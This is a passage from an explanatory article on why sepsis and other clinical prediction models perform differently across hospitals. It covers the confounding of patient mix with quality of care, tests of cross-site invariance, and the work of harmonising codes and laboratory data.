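At E, the model flags 270 of the 300 patients with sepsis and 70 of the 700 without it. Of these 340 patients, 230 die (216 with sepsis and 14 without), so mortality among flagged patients is 67.6%. At F, the model flags 630 patients with sepsis and 30 without it. Of these 660 patients, 510 die (504 with sepsis and 6 without), so mortality among flagged patients is 77.3%.

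The gap is 9.6 percentage points, although the disease and the care are the same at both hospitals. It arises because sepsis is more common at F, so a flagged patient there is more likely to have it. Mortality among unflagged patients is also 9.6 points higher at F (32.4% versus 22.7%).

In the rival explanation, the flag is always right. Then 340 patients would have sepsis at E and 660 at F, and the mortality of flagged patients would be the mortality of sepsis at each hospital. Patients in the same condition would therefore be doing worse at F.

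| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, E / F | 300 / 700 | 340 / 660 |
| Error rate of the flag | 10% | 0% |
| Mortality with sepsis, E / F | 80% / 80% | 67.6% / 77.3% |
| Mortality without sepsis, E / F | 20% / 20% | 22.7% / 32.4% |
| Flagged patients who die, E / F | 230 / 510 | 230 / 510 |
| Flagged patients who survive, E / F | 110 / 150 | 110 / 150 |
| Unflagged patients who die, E / F | 150 / 110 | 150 / 110 |
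| Unflagged patients who survive, E / F | 510 / 230 | 510 / 230 |
| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis from E to F | None | Risk of death rises by 9.6 points |

The records contain only the last four rows of counts, which are identical under both accounts. Any performance measure that researchers calculate from flags and outcomes is therefore identical too. The AUROC, for instance, is 0.71 at both hospitals under both accounts. The accounts differ only on things nobody recorded, such as what would happen to a patient who moved from E to F.

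Shahin and colleagues show that rival accounts also exist in which the flag makes mistakes, which is easier to believe than a flag that is never wrong. "Care" is also shorthand here for anything that changes the outcome for patients in the same physical condition, which could include how thoroughly a hospital follows up deaths after discharge.

Statisticians who compare hospital death rates have long known a version of this problem. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes the "case-mix adjustment fallacy" of adjusting for recorded differences between patients and attributing any remaining variation to the quality of care. At hospitals E and F, an analyst who adjusted for the flag would still find a gap of 9.6 points and might well conclude that F was the worse hospital.

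### Three conditions and the effect of a larger sample

If the different-patients account is right, mortality among flagged patients depends on how many of them really have sepsis:

mortality if flagged = 20% + 60% × share of flagged patients with sepsis

That share is 270/340, or 79.4%, at E and 630/660, or 95.5%, at F. The difference of 16 points, multiplied by 60%, gives the gap of 9.6 points. With only two possible states of health, Shahin and colleagues prove that a gap appears exactly when three conditions hold:

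- The patient's state affects the outcome.
- The share of patients in each state differs between the hospitals.
- The flag is imperfect, so that patients in both states can receive the same flag.

These are ordinary conditions. For any larger finite number of states, the researchers prove that a gap appears for almost all values of the model's parameters. The gap vanishes only if the effects of different patients cancel exactly.

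The example is extreme, since few hospitals have sepsis in 70% of their patients, but the same problem arises at lower rates. Suppose sepsis affects 4% of patients at one hospital and 7% at another, and a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. If 25% of patients with sepsis and 2% of the others die, mortality among flagged patients is 6.6% at the first hospital and 9.2% at the second. Flagged patients at the second hospital are nearly 40% more likely to die, even though care is the same at both.

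A larger sample helps researchers measure the gap. With about 340 flagged patients per hospital, a study of E and F would have an 80% chance of detecting it, and with 340,000 it would measure the gap to within about 0.2 points. However, any set of records is as probable under one account as under the other, so someone who thought the two accounts equally likely before the study should still think so afterward, whatever its size.

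### Testing whether a relationship is stable across hospitals

Researchers often look for relationships that stay the same from one hospital to the next, on the theory that medical practice varies but biology does not. They can check whether patients with the same score have the same outcome rate everywhere. Shahin and colleagues prove that a model will pass this test if three assumptions are all true:

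- Patients in the same physical condition have the same outcome risk at every hospital. Shahin and colleagues call this biological invariance.
- Neither the score nor the decision to order a test affects the outcome by itself.
- Patients with the same score have the same mix of underlying conditions at every hospital.

If the model fails, at least one assumption is false, but the failure alone is not enough to tell which. Hospitals E and F fail the test whether the difference is in their patients or their care. If the patients differ, biological invariance is true and the assumption about the mix of conditions is false. If the care differs, biological invariance is false and the assumption about the mix is true.

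A model can also pass the test when differences in treatment change patients' risk. Suppose half the flagged patients at each of two hospitals have a weak heart that nobody has recorded. The first hospital gives large volumes of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis that can harm people with weak hearts. There, 85% of flagged patients with weak hearts die, as do 65% of the others. The second hospital gives less fluid, and 65% of those with weak hearts die, as do 85% of the others. Mortality among flagged patients is 75% at both hospitals, so the model passes, although the difference in treatment changes each patient's risk by 20 percentage points.

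Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so passing the test is some evidence that all three assumptions hold. That evidence is weaker in a real study, where the model also passes if the effects nearly cancel and the remaining gap is too small to detect. Coincidence becomes a less convincing explanation if the relationship holds across many pairs of hospitals and several kinds of laboratory test. Shahin and colleagues want researchers to describe a result as consistent or inconsistent with the joint hypothesis, not as proof that biology is the same or different.

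### When a doctor decides who has the test

Researchers might also hope to find the influence of local practice within one hospital's records, by separating what a lactate result shows about the patient from what the decision to order it shows about the doctor's suspicions. The information from doctors' decisions can be substantial. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models that used only administrative and care-team activity data and performed almost as well as published models that used full records.

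The records do not include lactate levels for patients who were never tested, and those levels could have been strongly related to the patients' outcomes or not related at all. Shahin and colleagues describe two versions of the untested patients that both match the records. The lactate level and the test order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one version and 0.556 bits in the other, out of a maximum of one bit for a yes-or-no outcome. Because this total is uncertain, researchers cannot divide it between the level and the order from the records alone.

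Any method that gives a single answer must therefore assume something about the untested patients. *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) explains that observed data can never refute a broad class of such assumptions, because even unlimited sampling would recover only the distribution of the observed data.

Analysts often enter a code such as −1 where there is no result, which makes the problem harder to see because the lactate column then also records who had the test. Shahin and colleagues show that the standard ways of splitting the information will then count everything the test order reveals as shared with the lactate value. An analyst could conclude that lactate predicts death when only the doctor's suspicion does. The model may still predict well, but the analyst would have the wrong explanation for a drop in performance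 at a hospital where doctors order the test differently.

### What would settle the question

Hospitals E and F could identify the cause if they gave every patient an exact test for sepsis. Staff would count 300 and 700 cases, see how often the flag was wrong, and compare mortality among patients with sepsis. But the test would have to work identically at both hospitals and capture everything about a patient's condition that affects survival, which is a demanding standard. If patients with sepsis were older at F, for example, mortality would differ for reasons unrelated to care, even if staff knew exactly who had sepsis. A routine blood count removes the doctor's choice about whom to test, but two patients with the same count can still differ in many other ways.

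Two imperfect tests can replace an exact one. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* credits the method to Hui and Walter and explains it by counting. Two yes-or-no tests can give four combinations of results, so each hospital supplies three independent proportions, and two hospitals supply six. There are also six unknowns: the frequency of sepsis at each hospital, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Once these are known, the mortality of patients with and without sepsis at each hospital follows from two more equations. The method works only if sepsis is more common at one hospital than at the other, which is the same difference in patient mix that caused the confusion between E and F. If sepsis were equally common at both, the second hospital would just repeat the first one's three proportions.

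*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies the method to cattle, lists two further assumptions. The tests must be equally accurate in both populations, and among animals with the same disease status, the result of one test must not help to predict the other. Shahin and colleagues must also assume that, among patients with the same disease status, the outcome is independent of the test results. Such independence is doubtful in sepsis, because the sickest patients are more likely to test positive on both tests and to die.

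Researchers cannot easily check for this kind of dependence. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which were related among diseased patients. The usual checks identified the related pair only 10% to 12% of the time and flagged an unrelated pair in 50% to 65% of cases. Assuming independence typically made the related tests look about nine percentage points more sensitive than they were. With two tests and two hospitals, the model fits six unknowns to six proportions exactly, so researchers have no data left to check the fit. Even so, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

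A less demanding option is to find out how often the flag is wrong. If it makes the same share of errors at both hospitals, and among patients with and without sepsis, the true frequency of sepsis is:

share with sepsis = (share flagged − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate)

At E, where the model flags 34% of patients, an error rate of 5% implies that 32% have sepsis. Shahin and colleagues use this to calculate the largest gap that a difference in patients could produce alone. The same equations give the mortality among patients with sepsis that would match each hospital's records.

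| Assumed error rate | Patients with sepsis, E / F | Largest gap from patient mix alone | Mortality with sepsis, E / F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% / 67% | 2.9 points | 69.5% / 77.8% |
| 5% | 32% / 68% | 7.5 points | 72.8% / 78.5% |
| 10% | 30% / 70% | 16.0 points | 80.0% / 80.0% |
| 15% | 27% / 73% | 26.0 points | 91.1% / 81.8% |

If the error rate is below about 6.3%, differences in patient mix cannot explain the whole 9.6-point mortality gap among flagged patients. If the calculation must also match the unflagged patients, equal mortality fits only at an error rate of exactly 10%. At 5%, patient mix and care each explain part of the gap. At 15%, patients with sepsis do better at F, even though more of the flagged patients die there. Because the records do not contain the error rate, they cannot establish even which hospital provides better care.

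Hospitals can estimate the error rate by having doctors review a sample of charts, as researchers have done for sepsis definitions that a computer applies to records. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* reports a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98% for a US definition, and 89% and 99% for a Swedish one. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports 84% and 99% for a third. In all three, the share of sepsis cases missed is much larger than the share of patients without sepsis who are wrongly flagged, so a serious analysis would need separate rates for missed cases and false alarms.

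Correcting for coding errors would also require separate error rates for each hospital. Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, reviewed 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals and found that billing codes identified between 10.7% and 58.5% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. Hospitals' risk-adjusted sepsis mortality calculated from codes had almost no correlation (0.09) with the same measure calculated from charts.

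Unequal error rates in a sepsis flag can create a gap between hospitals even when their patients and care are the same. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have sepsis, and mortality is, as before, 80% with sepsis and 20% without it. At both hospitals, the flag wrongly marks 10% of patients without sepsis, but it catches 90% of sepsis cases at the first and only 50% at the second. Mortality among flagged patients is then 74% at the first hospital and 70% at the second, while among unflagged patients it is 26% and 41%. An error rate measured from one hospital's charts is therefore a poor estimate of another's.

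Hospitals can also change something on purpose. If randomly chosen wards started measuring lactate in every patient while others carried on as before, the patients would be similar on average. The change in ordering would then explain any systematic difference in how well a model worked, provided nothing else changed at the same time. That difference would include the effects of whatever doctors did in response to the extra results. Large hospitals can run trials of roughly this kind. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes one in which 45 wards switched on a sepsis alert in random order, while the software calculated it without displaying it in the others. That trial varied who saw the alert rather than who had a test.

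Sometimes the way services are organised assigns patients to hospitals almost at random. Which hospital an emergency patient reaches depends partly on which ambulance company responds, and Doyle, Graves and colleagues (2015) used this in *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care*. If the choice of company is unrelated to how ill the patient is, similar patients end up at different hospitals. Patients taken to higher-cost hospitals did better, and an increase of one standard deviation in Medicare payments was associated with a fall in mortality of four percentage points. Differences in care between hospitals can therefore be large enough to matter, and it would be unwise to assume that patient mix explains a gap just because it could.

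### How far the result reaches

The theorem applies to a simplified hospital, and its most doubtful assumption is that ordering a test does not itself change the outcome. In sepsis, a high lactate result can prompt treatment, and *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* cites a study in which patients whose lactate was measured late also got antibiotics later. Shahin and colleagues say that the identification problem "changes form" when testing affects the outcome, and their proofs do not cover that case. The problem seems unlikely to become easier, since researchers would also have to estimate the effect of testing.

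They also assume that the flag has the same error rate at every hospital, but dropping this assumption only adds possible explanations. Their model covers patients at a single point in time and uses a fixed score. Real records show the order of events, which researchers may be able to use, but only with further assumptions.

Shahin and colleagues prove that records of this kind cannot establish whether biological invariance is true, but they do not rule out useful limits on how far it fails. For instance, if doctors at E and F were sure that the flag's error rate was between 8% and 12%, they could exclude a large difference in care. If they also knew from outside the records that the two hospitals share staff and written protocols, a difference in patients would become a more likely explanation than a difference in care, even though the data fit both equally well.

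### Separate models for the disease and the hospital

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, propose separating patients from practice in the software by replacing a single prediction model with two. Each hospital would train its own process model, which infers the patient's actual condition from tests, codes and notes, allowing for local habits of ordering and recording. A disease model would then predict the outcome from that condition. Disease should behave much the same everywhere, so hospitals could share the disease model and even pool their data to train it.

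The retinal scan system described earlier worked like this, with its first stage as the process model. But its developers had the advantage of knowing that the hidden variables were layers of tissue, which people could label by hand. When a patient has suspected sepsis, nobody can label the true physical condition by looking at the record.

Lasko and colleagues recognise that the process model must estimate the patient's condition accurately, or differences between hospitals will affect the disease model. At hospitals E and F, for example, a process model that labelled every flagged patient as having sepsis would be right 90% of the time, but the disease model would still be left with a 9.6-point gap between the hospitals' death rates. If the process model instead passed on a probability of sepsis, it would give flagged patients 79.4% at E and 95.5% at F. A single disease model with mortality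 of 80% for patients with sepsis and 20% for those without would then predict the correct death rate at both hospitals.

But to calculate those probabilities, the process model needs the rate of sepsis at each hospital and the flag's error rate. The records are equally consistent with a flag that is never wrong, and if the flag is never wrong, no single disease model works at both hospitals. The proposal therefore assumes biological invariance, which software cannot confirm by learning from the records alone. Lasko and colleagues expect that enough variables would make the estimates accurate. They may be right in practice, and Shahin and colleagues agree that the ambiguity disappears if the record determines everything about the patient's condition that affects the outcome, but it is hard to know when a record does this.

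In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove more generally that no method can recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data without assumptions about both the method and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that one can mix the true factors into a different set that generates exactly the same data.

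Lasko and colleagues report a promising first step that relies on one such assumption, that the hidden variables are statistically independent. From a large set of health records, a program extracted 2,000 patterns without being told what to look for, and a second model used them to predict liver transplants ten years ahead. Its top predictors matched the leading causes of the most common liver cancer, in the right order. This suggests that the patterns correspond to real diseases. The study did not test whether the patterns keep the same meaning at another hospital, which the proposal requires.

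Some related methods come with proofs that they will work at a new site. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) considers hidden subgroups of patients whose sizes differ between sites. It shows that extra variables at the original site, including an indirect sign of the subgroup, are enough to find the best predictor for the new site without any outcomes from there. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) extends the approach and adds the requirement that any subgroup at the new site also exist at the original one. These methods could help hospital F make good predictions if the sites differ only in their patients, but they assume this and cannot show whether it is true.

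A hospital that only wants good predictions may just need to retrain an ordinary model on local data, which Lasko and colleagues accept can be practical and effective. They value the separation mainly for what it could teach about disease and how hospitals work. To trust those lessons, each hospital would need to establish the true condition of a sample of patients by some other means, such as careful chart review, and repeat this as its practices changed.

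## Differences in measurement and coding, and the cost of making data comparable

Before testing a model, researchers can remove some differences between hospitals' data by converting units, translating codes and aligning timestamps. Mapping several sites' data to common variables, codes, units and definitions is called harmonisation, and no model can run at a second hospital without some of it. Harmonisation cannot remove differences in the care patients received. The work is slow, and a mistake in it can lower a model's score just as a real difference between the hospitals can.

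### From hospital B's records to the model's inputs

If hospital B wants to test hospital A's sepsis model, an ethics board first has to approve the use of the records, and the two hospitals have to agree on who may see them. Voss, Blacketer and colleagues (2023), in *European Health Data & Evidence Network*, followed 25 organisations in 11 countries as they converted their records to a common format. One waited more than six months for its ethics board and could do nothing in the meantime.

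Programmers then extract the data. Many hospitals copy their live records into a separate research database so that large queries do not interrupt clinical work. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports that a new entry at the University of Michigan took between a day and a week to reach the research database. A model that has to warn doctors the same day needs a faster feed, so one hospital may supply the same model with data by two different routes.

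The extracted data still use B's own codes. A's model takes one lactate input, but B may have four local codes for lactate, depending on the analyser and on whether the blood came from an artery or a vein. Someone who knows both the medicine and the local system has to decide which of the four to use.

A laboratory result can have the right code but a wrong or missing unit. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, examined 6.3 billion laboratory results from American cancer patients and found that only 73% had the expected unit. Their software raised this to 99.7% by changing codes, converting values and filling in missing units. Both researchers work for the company whose database they corrected, and they measured success with the same table of expected units that guides the corrections. The 99.7%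 therefore shows only how many results have the expected unit, and some of the values could still be wrong.

Some of the corrections are educated guesses. If a result is in g/dL and the software expects mg/dL, the unit may be correct and the value needs multiplying by 1,000, or someone may have left out the "m" and the value should stay as it is. The software chooses the interpretation that puts the value within a plausible range or, if both do, the one closer to the typical value. This will be right for most patients but could be wrong for the sickest. For example, kappa light chains, blood proteins that can rise in multiple myeloma, have a plausible range of 0.1 to 5,000 mg/L, so a rule like this could turn a true 2,000 mg/L, recorded as 2 g/L, into 2 mg/L.

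The team also has to align the time stamps. Nurses may enter a blood pressure hours after taking it and backdate the entry. If B's test uses the backdated time, the model receives a reading at 2 pm that nobody entered until 6 pm, and it will score better in the test than it could on the ward. Ötles and colleagues found that staff updated even patients' home addresses and body mass index during a stay as they learned more, so an extract made months later can contain information the live system did not have.

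Next, the team rebuilds the outcome by applying A's definition of sepsis to B's cultures, antibiotics and laboratory results, which also need mapping. Then it checks the result. The organisations that Voss and colleagues followed ran a set of automated checks a median of three times. The first run mostly found formatting errors, and errors in mapping local codes tended to appear only in later runs.

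### Common data models and laboratory codes

If ten hospitals wanted to exchange models and each pair translated its records separately, they would need 90 translations, one in each direction for every pair. With a common data model, each hospital translates its records once, into a shared format.

OMOP, named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, is a general format of this kind. It has standard tables for a person's diagnoses, drugs, procedures and measurements, and a standard vocabulary that replaces local codes. *Integrating real-world data from Brazil and Pakistan* describes more than 3,000 quality checks that test whether a converted database is plausible, complete and correctly formatted. CLIF, the Common Longitudinal ICU data Format, covers only intensive care. Some of its 23 tables record things that a general format may cover in less detail, such as ventilator settings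 and the position a patient is lying in. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)*, which introduced the format, reports that eight health systems had already adopted it.

Standard codes for laboratory tests usually come from LOINC, which has more than 104,000 codes. Each code combines six attributes, including the substance measured, the kind of sample and the way the laboratory reports the result. Glucose in blood has one code when the laboratory reports it as mass per volume (mg/dL) and another when it reports moles per volume (mmol/L), although multiplying by a constant converts one result to the other. A technician who does not know the method or the sample type can easily choose a similar but incorrect code.

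Laboratory tests often have inconsistent codes or none. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared the codes used at five laboratories with those the manufacturers recommended for the same tests, and found that they differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%). In *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* (Richesson, Campion and colleagues, 2025), 15 American research centres estimated the share of their laboratory tests that had a LOINC code, and the estimates ranged from 8% to 97%.

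A data request can miss existing results when hospitals code the same test differently. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* reports that German university hospitals used various codes for tests such as creatinine, a measure of kidney function. If researchers did not adapt their list of codes to the participating hospitals, more patients appeared to have no result.

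### How long it takes and who does it

Voss and colleagues give the best figures on how long conversion takes. The 21 organisations that finished with help from the project's specialists took a median of 358 days to convert a database to OMOP, with a range of 172 to 622. Mapping codes and checking quality took longest, with medians of 115 and 98 days. Eleven of the 21 named code mapping as one of the hardest steps.

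These figures are in calendar days, including many when nobody was working. At one organisation the mapping took 348 days, mostly because the team was being reorganised. Staff worked on the conversion part-time during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they also had a grant and expert support, so the figures could be too high or too low for an ordinary hospital. A second conversion can also take much less work than the first. One organisation did no mapping because it was about to adopt the same record system as another and could reuse that organisation's work.

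A few projects report how long the work took. *Transformation and Evaluation of the MIMIC Database* reports that converting a large intensive care database to OMOP took two developers 500 hours. *From fragmentation to federation* reports that mapping the vocabulary alone took more than 100 person-hours at a treatment centre in Uganda that had no standard codes. Converting data to a small format is quicker. *Developing and testing a protocol using a common data model* reports that 25 European countries each needed between 8 hours and 4.5 weeks to put national birth data into a short list of shared variables. A sepsis model needs many more variables, with exact times.

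None of these studies gives a cost in money. Richesson and colleagues asked 19 research centres about their resources for LOINC, and only two could say how much staff time they had set aside to keep the codes up to date. Nearly half had no specific budget for it. Hospitals therefore have very little evidence for estimating what they would pay to harmonise their records for one model.

### An experiment with standard vocabularies

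Kiser, Eilbeck and colleagues (2022) tested whether broader codes help a model work at another hospital in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*. They developed models on 5,775 operations at the University of Utah and tested them on 15,434 at Intermountain Healthcare, which used a different company's record system. The models used diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests from the 30 days after surgery to detect four kinds of infection in that period. Trained reviewers at both places had read the charts under the same national programme, so different written definitions of infection cannot explain a drop in performance.

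One set of models used detailed codes, and the other used the broader groups that contain them. For urinary tract infection, for example, 10 detailed diagnosis codes appeared only at Utah, 5 only at Intermountain and 11 at both, but all of them belong to a single group. Overall, 45% of the detailed codes in Utah's data never appeared at Intermountain, whereas every group appeared at both.

| Infection | Detailed codes, AUROC at Utah / Intermountain | Drop | Grouped codes, AUROC at Utah / Intermountain | Drop |
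|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical site infection | 0.906 / 0.763 | 0.143 | 0.904 / 0.833 | 0.071 |
| Pneumonia | 0.953 / 0.683 | 0.270 | 0.994 / 0.973 | 0.021 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 / 0.890 | 0.074 | 0.948 / 0.883 | 0.065 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.898 / 0.886 | 0.012 | 0.936 / 0.929 | 0.007 |

Performance dropped less with grouped codes for all four infections, and barely dropped for pneumonia. The pneumonia result is unlikely to be due to chance, because grouping the codes raised the AUROC at Intermountain from 0.683 to 0.973 on the same patients, 171 of whom had pneumonia.

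The sepsis result is less encouraging. The grouped model lost a little performance at Intermountain and more at Utah, which slightly narrowed the gap between them. The sepsis model without grouping is therefore the better choice for a hospital, even though its performance drops more between sites.

The small differences may also be noise. Kiser and colleagues report very narrow confidence intervals, about ±0.004 for the detailed pneumonia model at Utah. But that test included only about 13 patients with pneumonia, and a standard formula gives a margin of about ±0.08. They seem to have calculated the uncertainty of an average over 1,000 resamples, which is much smaller than the uncertainty of the test itself. Chance could easily produce the changes of less than 0.01 for sepsis and urinary tract infection.

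The grouped and detailed models also used different algorithms for all four infections, because the researchers picked the best of four algorithms separately for each model. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the algorithm rather than the grouping.

Kiser and colleagues also tested keeping the detailed codes but removing those that did not appear at both sites. This reduced the pneumonia drop by 0.226, compared with 0.250 for grouping, so most of that drop seems to have come from codes the model relied on at Utah and never saw at Intermountain. For surgical site infection, removing the unshared codes reduced the drop by only about half as much as grouping did. For urinary tract infection, it made the drop larger.

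For surgical site infection, they also grouped one type of data at a time. Grouping only the drugs reduced the drop by 0.054, only the diagnoses by 0.049 and only the laboratory tests by 0.012. These reductions add up to 0.115, but grouping all three types together reduced the drop by only 0.072. The effects overlap, so they can't be read as separate shares of the drop.

### A coding change within one hospital

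Codes also change over time. In October 2015 American hospitals moved from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10), which has different codes for the same diagnoses. *AI Gone Astray*, by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, blames this switch for a sepsis model's decline in performance. The paper is the technical part of an investigation by MIT researchers and the news outlet STAT.

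Epic's model is not public, so researchers built two imitations from its published list of inputs: a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads the hourly data in sequence. They used the records of about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, training the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and testing them on later ones. The network's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, hardly better than guessing.

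To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues removed the nine inputs that depended on ICD codes, such as diabetes and heart failure, and retrained both models with the other settings unchanged.

| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with ICD codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 | 0.204 |
| Network without ICD codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.045 |
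| Regression with ICD codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.080 |
| Regression without ICD codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 | 0.082 |

Without the codes, the network lost 0.045 instead of 0.204, and the collapse after 2013 disappeared. This is fairly strong evidence that the switch to ICD-10 explains the network's decline. But the regression lost as much without the codes as with them, so the switch does not explain its decline. The coding change and the patients were the same for both models, so the damage depended on how each model used the codes.

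The timing of the code switch only roughly matches the decline in performance. The network's performance had already fallen to 0.578 in 2014–2016, although the hospital used the old codes for the first 21 of those 36 months. If the switch was responsible, performance should have dropped suddenly in October 2015, but this would be hard to check because the database shifts each patient's dates at random to protect privacy. Keeping the original network and translating the later codes back into ICD-9 would have been a more direct test, because removing the inputs and retraining produces a different model, whose performance may change differently over time for other reasons.

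Something else must explain the rest of the decline. Over the decade, doctors took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. These changes are connected because the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order cultures. Yang and colleagues plotted the changes but did not test how much they contributed to the decline. Models that used mainly vital signs, to imitate a product from the company Dascena, declined by only 0.016 and 0.047.

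### When harmonisation creates or hides a drop

A mapping error alone can cause a performance drop as large as those often seen between hospitals. Suppose a crude sepsis model flags every patient with a high lactate result. At hospital A, it flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, giving an AUROC of 0.75. Hospital B has identical patients and care, but the team overlooks one of B's lactate codes and loses 40% of the results, which the software then treats as normal. The model now flags 36% of patients with sepsis and 6% of the others, and the AUROC falls to 0.65. Anyone who assumed the mapping was correct would look for the cause in B's patients or doctors.

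Harmonisation can also hide a performance drop. If hospital A's model uses an input that hospital B does not record, the team may remove that input at both hospitals. The model's score at A then falls towards its score at B, which narrows the gap without improving anything for B's patients. The gap for the grouped sepsis model at Utah and Intermountain narrowed in a similar way.

Ötles and colleagues measured the effect of the data pipeline directly, in a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The model ran on a live feed at the University of Michigan from July 2020 to June 2021, without showing its scores to staff. The researchers later extracted the same 26,864 hospital stays from the research database and ran the same model on them. With both results, and the previous year's result from the research database, they could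 divide the decline in AUROC between the two years:

total drop = change over time + change of pipeline

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

On these figures, the pipeline accounts for more than the whole drop, and the model's performance would have improved slightly if the data had come through the same pipeline. However, there were only 188 infections, and none of the differences in AUROC was statistically significant. The comparison is also less precise than it could have been, because the researchers resampled the two versions of the data separately even though both contained the same patients.

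The Brier score shows the opposite pattern. It worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 over time, but only from 0.186 to 0.189 with the change of pipeline. All three scores are poor, since predicting zero risk for everyone would have scored 0.007.

The team also traced the pipeline's effect to particular inputs. In the first half of the year, replacing the live feed's medication histories with those from the research database raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Replacing the patients' current medications raised it by 0.005, and no other group of inputs raised it by more than 0.003. Programmers can act on a finding like this. The pipeline's effect also matters when comparing hospitals, because if A's score comes from a research database and B's from a live feed, part of the drop between them may be unrelated to either hospital's patients.

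### What remains when the codes match

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much performance models still lose across health systems when the data have been carefully harmonised. The study used 122,251 intensive care stays at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess. Experts had mapped all the data to CLIF. The researchers trained models at each system to predict 12 events after the first day, including death, mechanical ventilation and dangerously high potassium, and tested every model at all three.

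| Type of model | Average AUROC at home | Average AUROC elsewhere | Transfer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |
| LightGBM (many small decision trees) | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Event model, short training | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 |
| Event model, long training | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |

Each system's patients count equally in both averages, so the penalty compares imported models with local ones on the same patients. If one system's patients are hard to rank, as at hospital D, both averages fall. Hard-to-rank patients therefore can't explain the losses of nearly 0.08 for the two conventional models.

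Burkhart and colleagues list several differences that shared codes do not remove, including treatment, how often staff take measurements and how much they write down. Harmonisation may also have contributed to the performance loss. The researchers sorted each test's values into ten bands, which they set using the Boston data and applied unchanged in Chicago. The Boston records also start in 2008, and the others in 2018. Nobody ran the same models on unharmonised data, so the study cannot show how much CLIF helped.

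The event models seem to lose much less performance when moved between health systems, but the comparison with the conventional models may not be fair. An event model treats a hospital stay as a sequence of events and learns to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. A simple classifier then uses the model's internal summary of the stay to predict an outcome. The paper describes fitting this classifier on each health system's own training patients. If the researchers did this for imported event models too, those models had a local adjustment that the conventional ones lacked, and the 0.025 does not measure the loss of a fixed model.

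Two laboratories can also use the same code correctly and still get different results. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* (Luu, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) found six tests that shared LOINC codes but gave very different results at two institutions, because the manufacturers had not calibrated the tests to a common standard.

The effect on a model depends on the kind of error. Suppose a model ranks patients by a single blood marker, whose values follow a bell curve with the same spread in patients with and without sepsis. If B's analyser adds random error, the AUROC becomes:

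AUROC at B = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC at A) / √(1 + r))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the variance of the added error divided by the marker's variance within each group at A. With an AUROC of 0.85 at A and r = 0.5, the AUROC at B is 0.80. The predicted risks also become too extreme, because the noisier marker should have only two thirds of its original weight.

If B's analyser instead reads every result 0.5 units too high, the patients' ranking stays the same but their predicted risks are wrong. In a logistic model that gives the marker a weight of 0.8 per unit, the predicted odds are about 1.5 times too high, and a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 14%. In both cases, patients with the same recorded value have different risks at A and B, so the records show an outcome shift although the disease is the same. Routine records alone are often not enough to distinguish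 this measurement difference from a real difference in risk, but the two laboratories could check by running the same blood samples on both analysers.

Doctors' test-ordering habits are harder to standardise than laboratory analysers. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how well 272 laboratory tests predicted three-year survival in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of its result. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and in 118 of these (68%) the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last such test predicted survival better than the result did.

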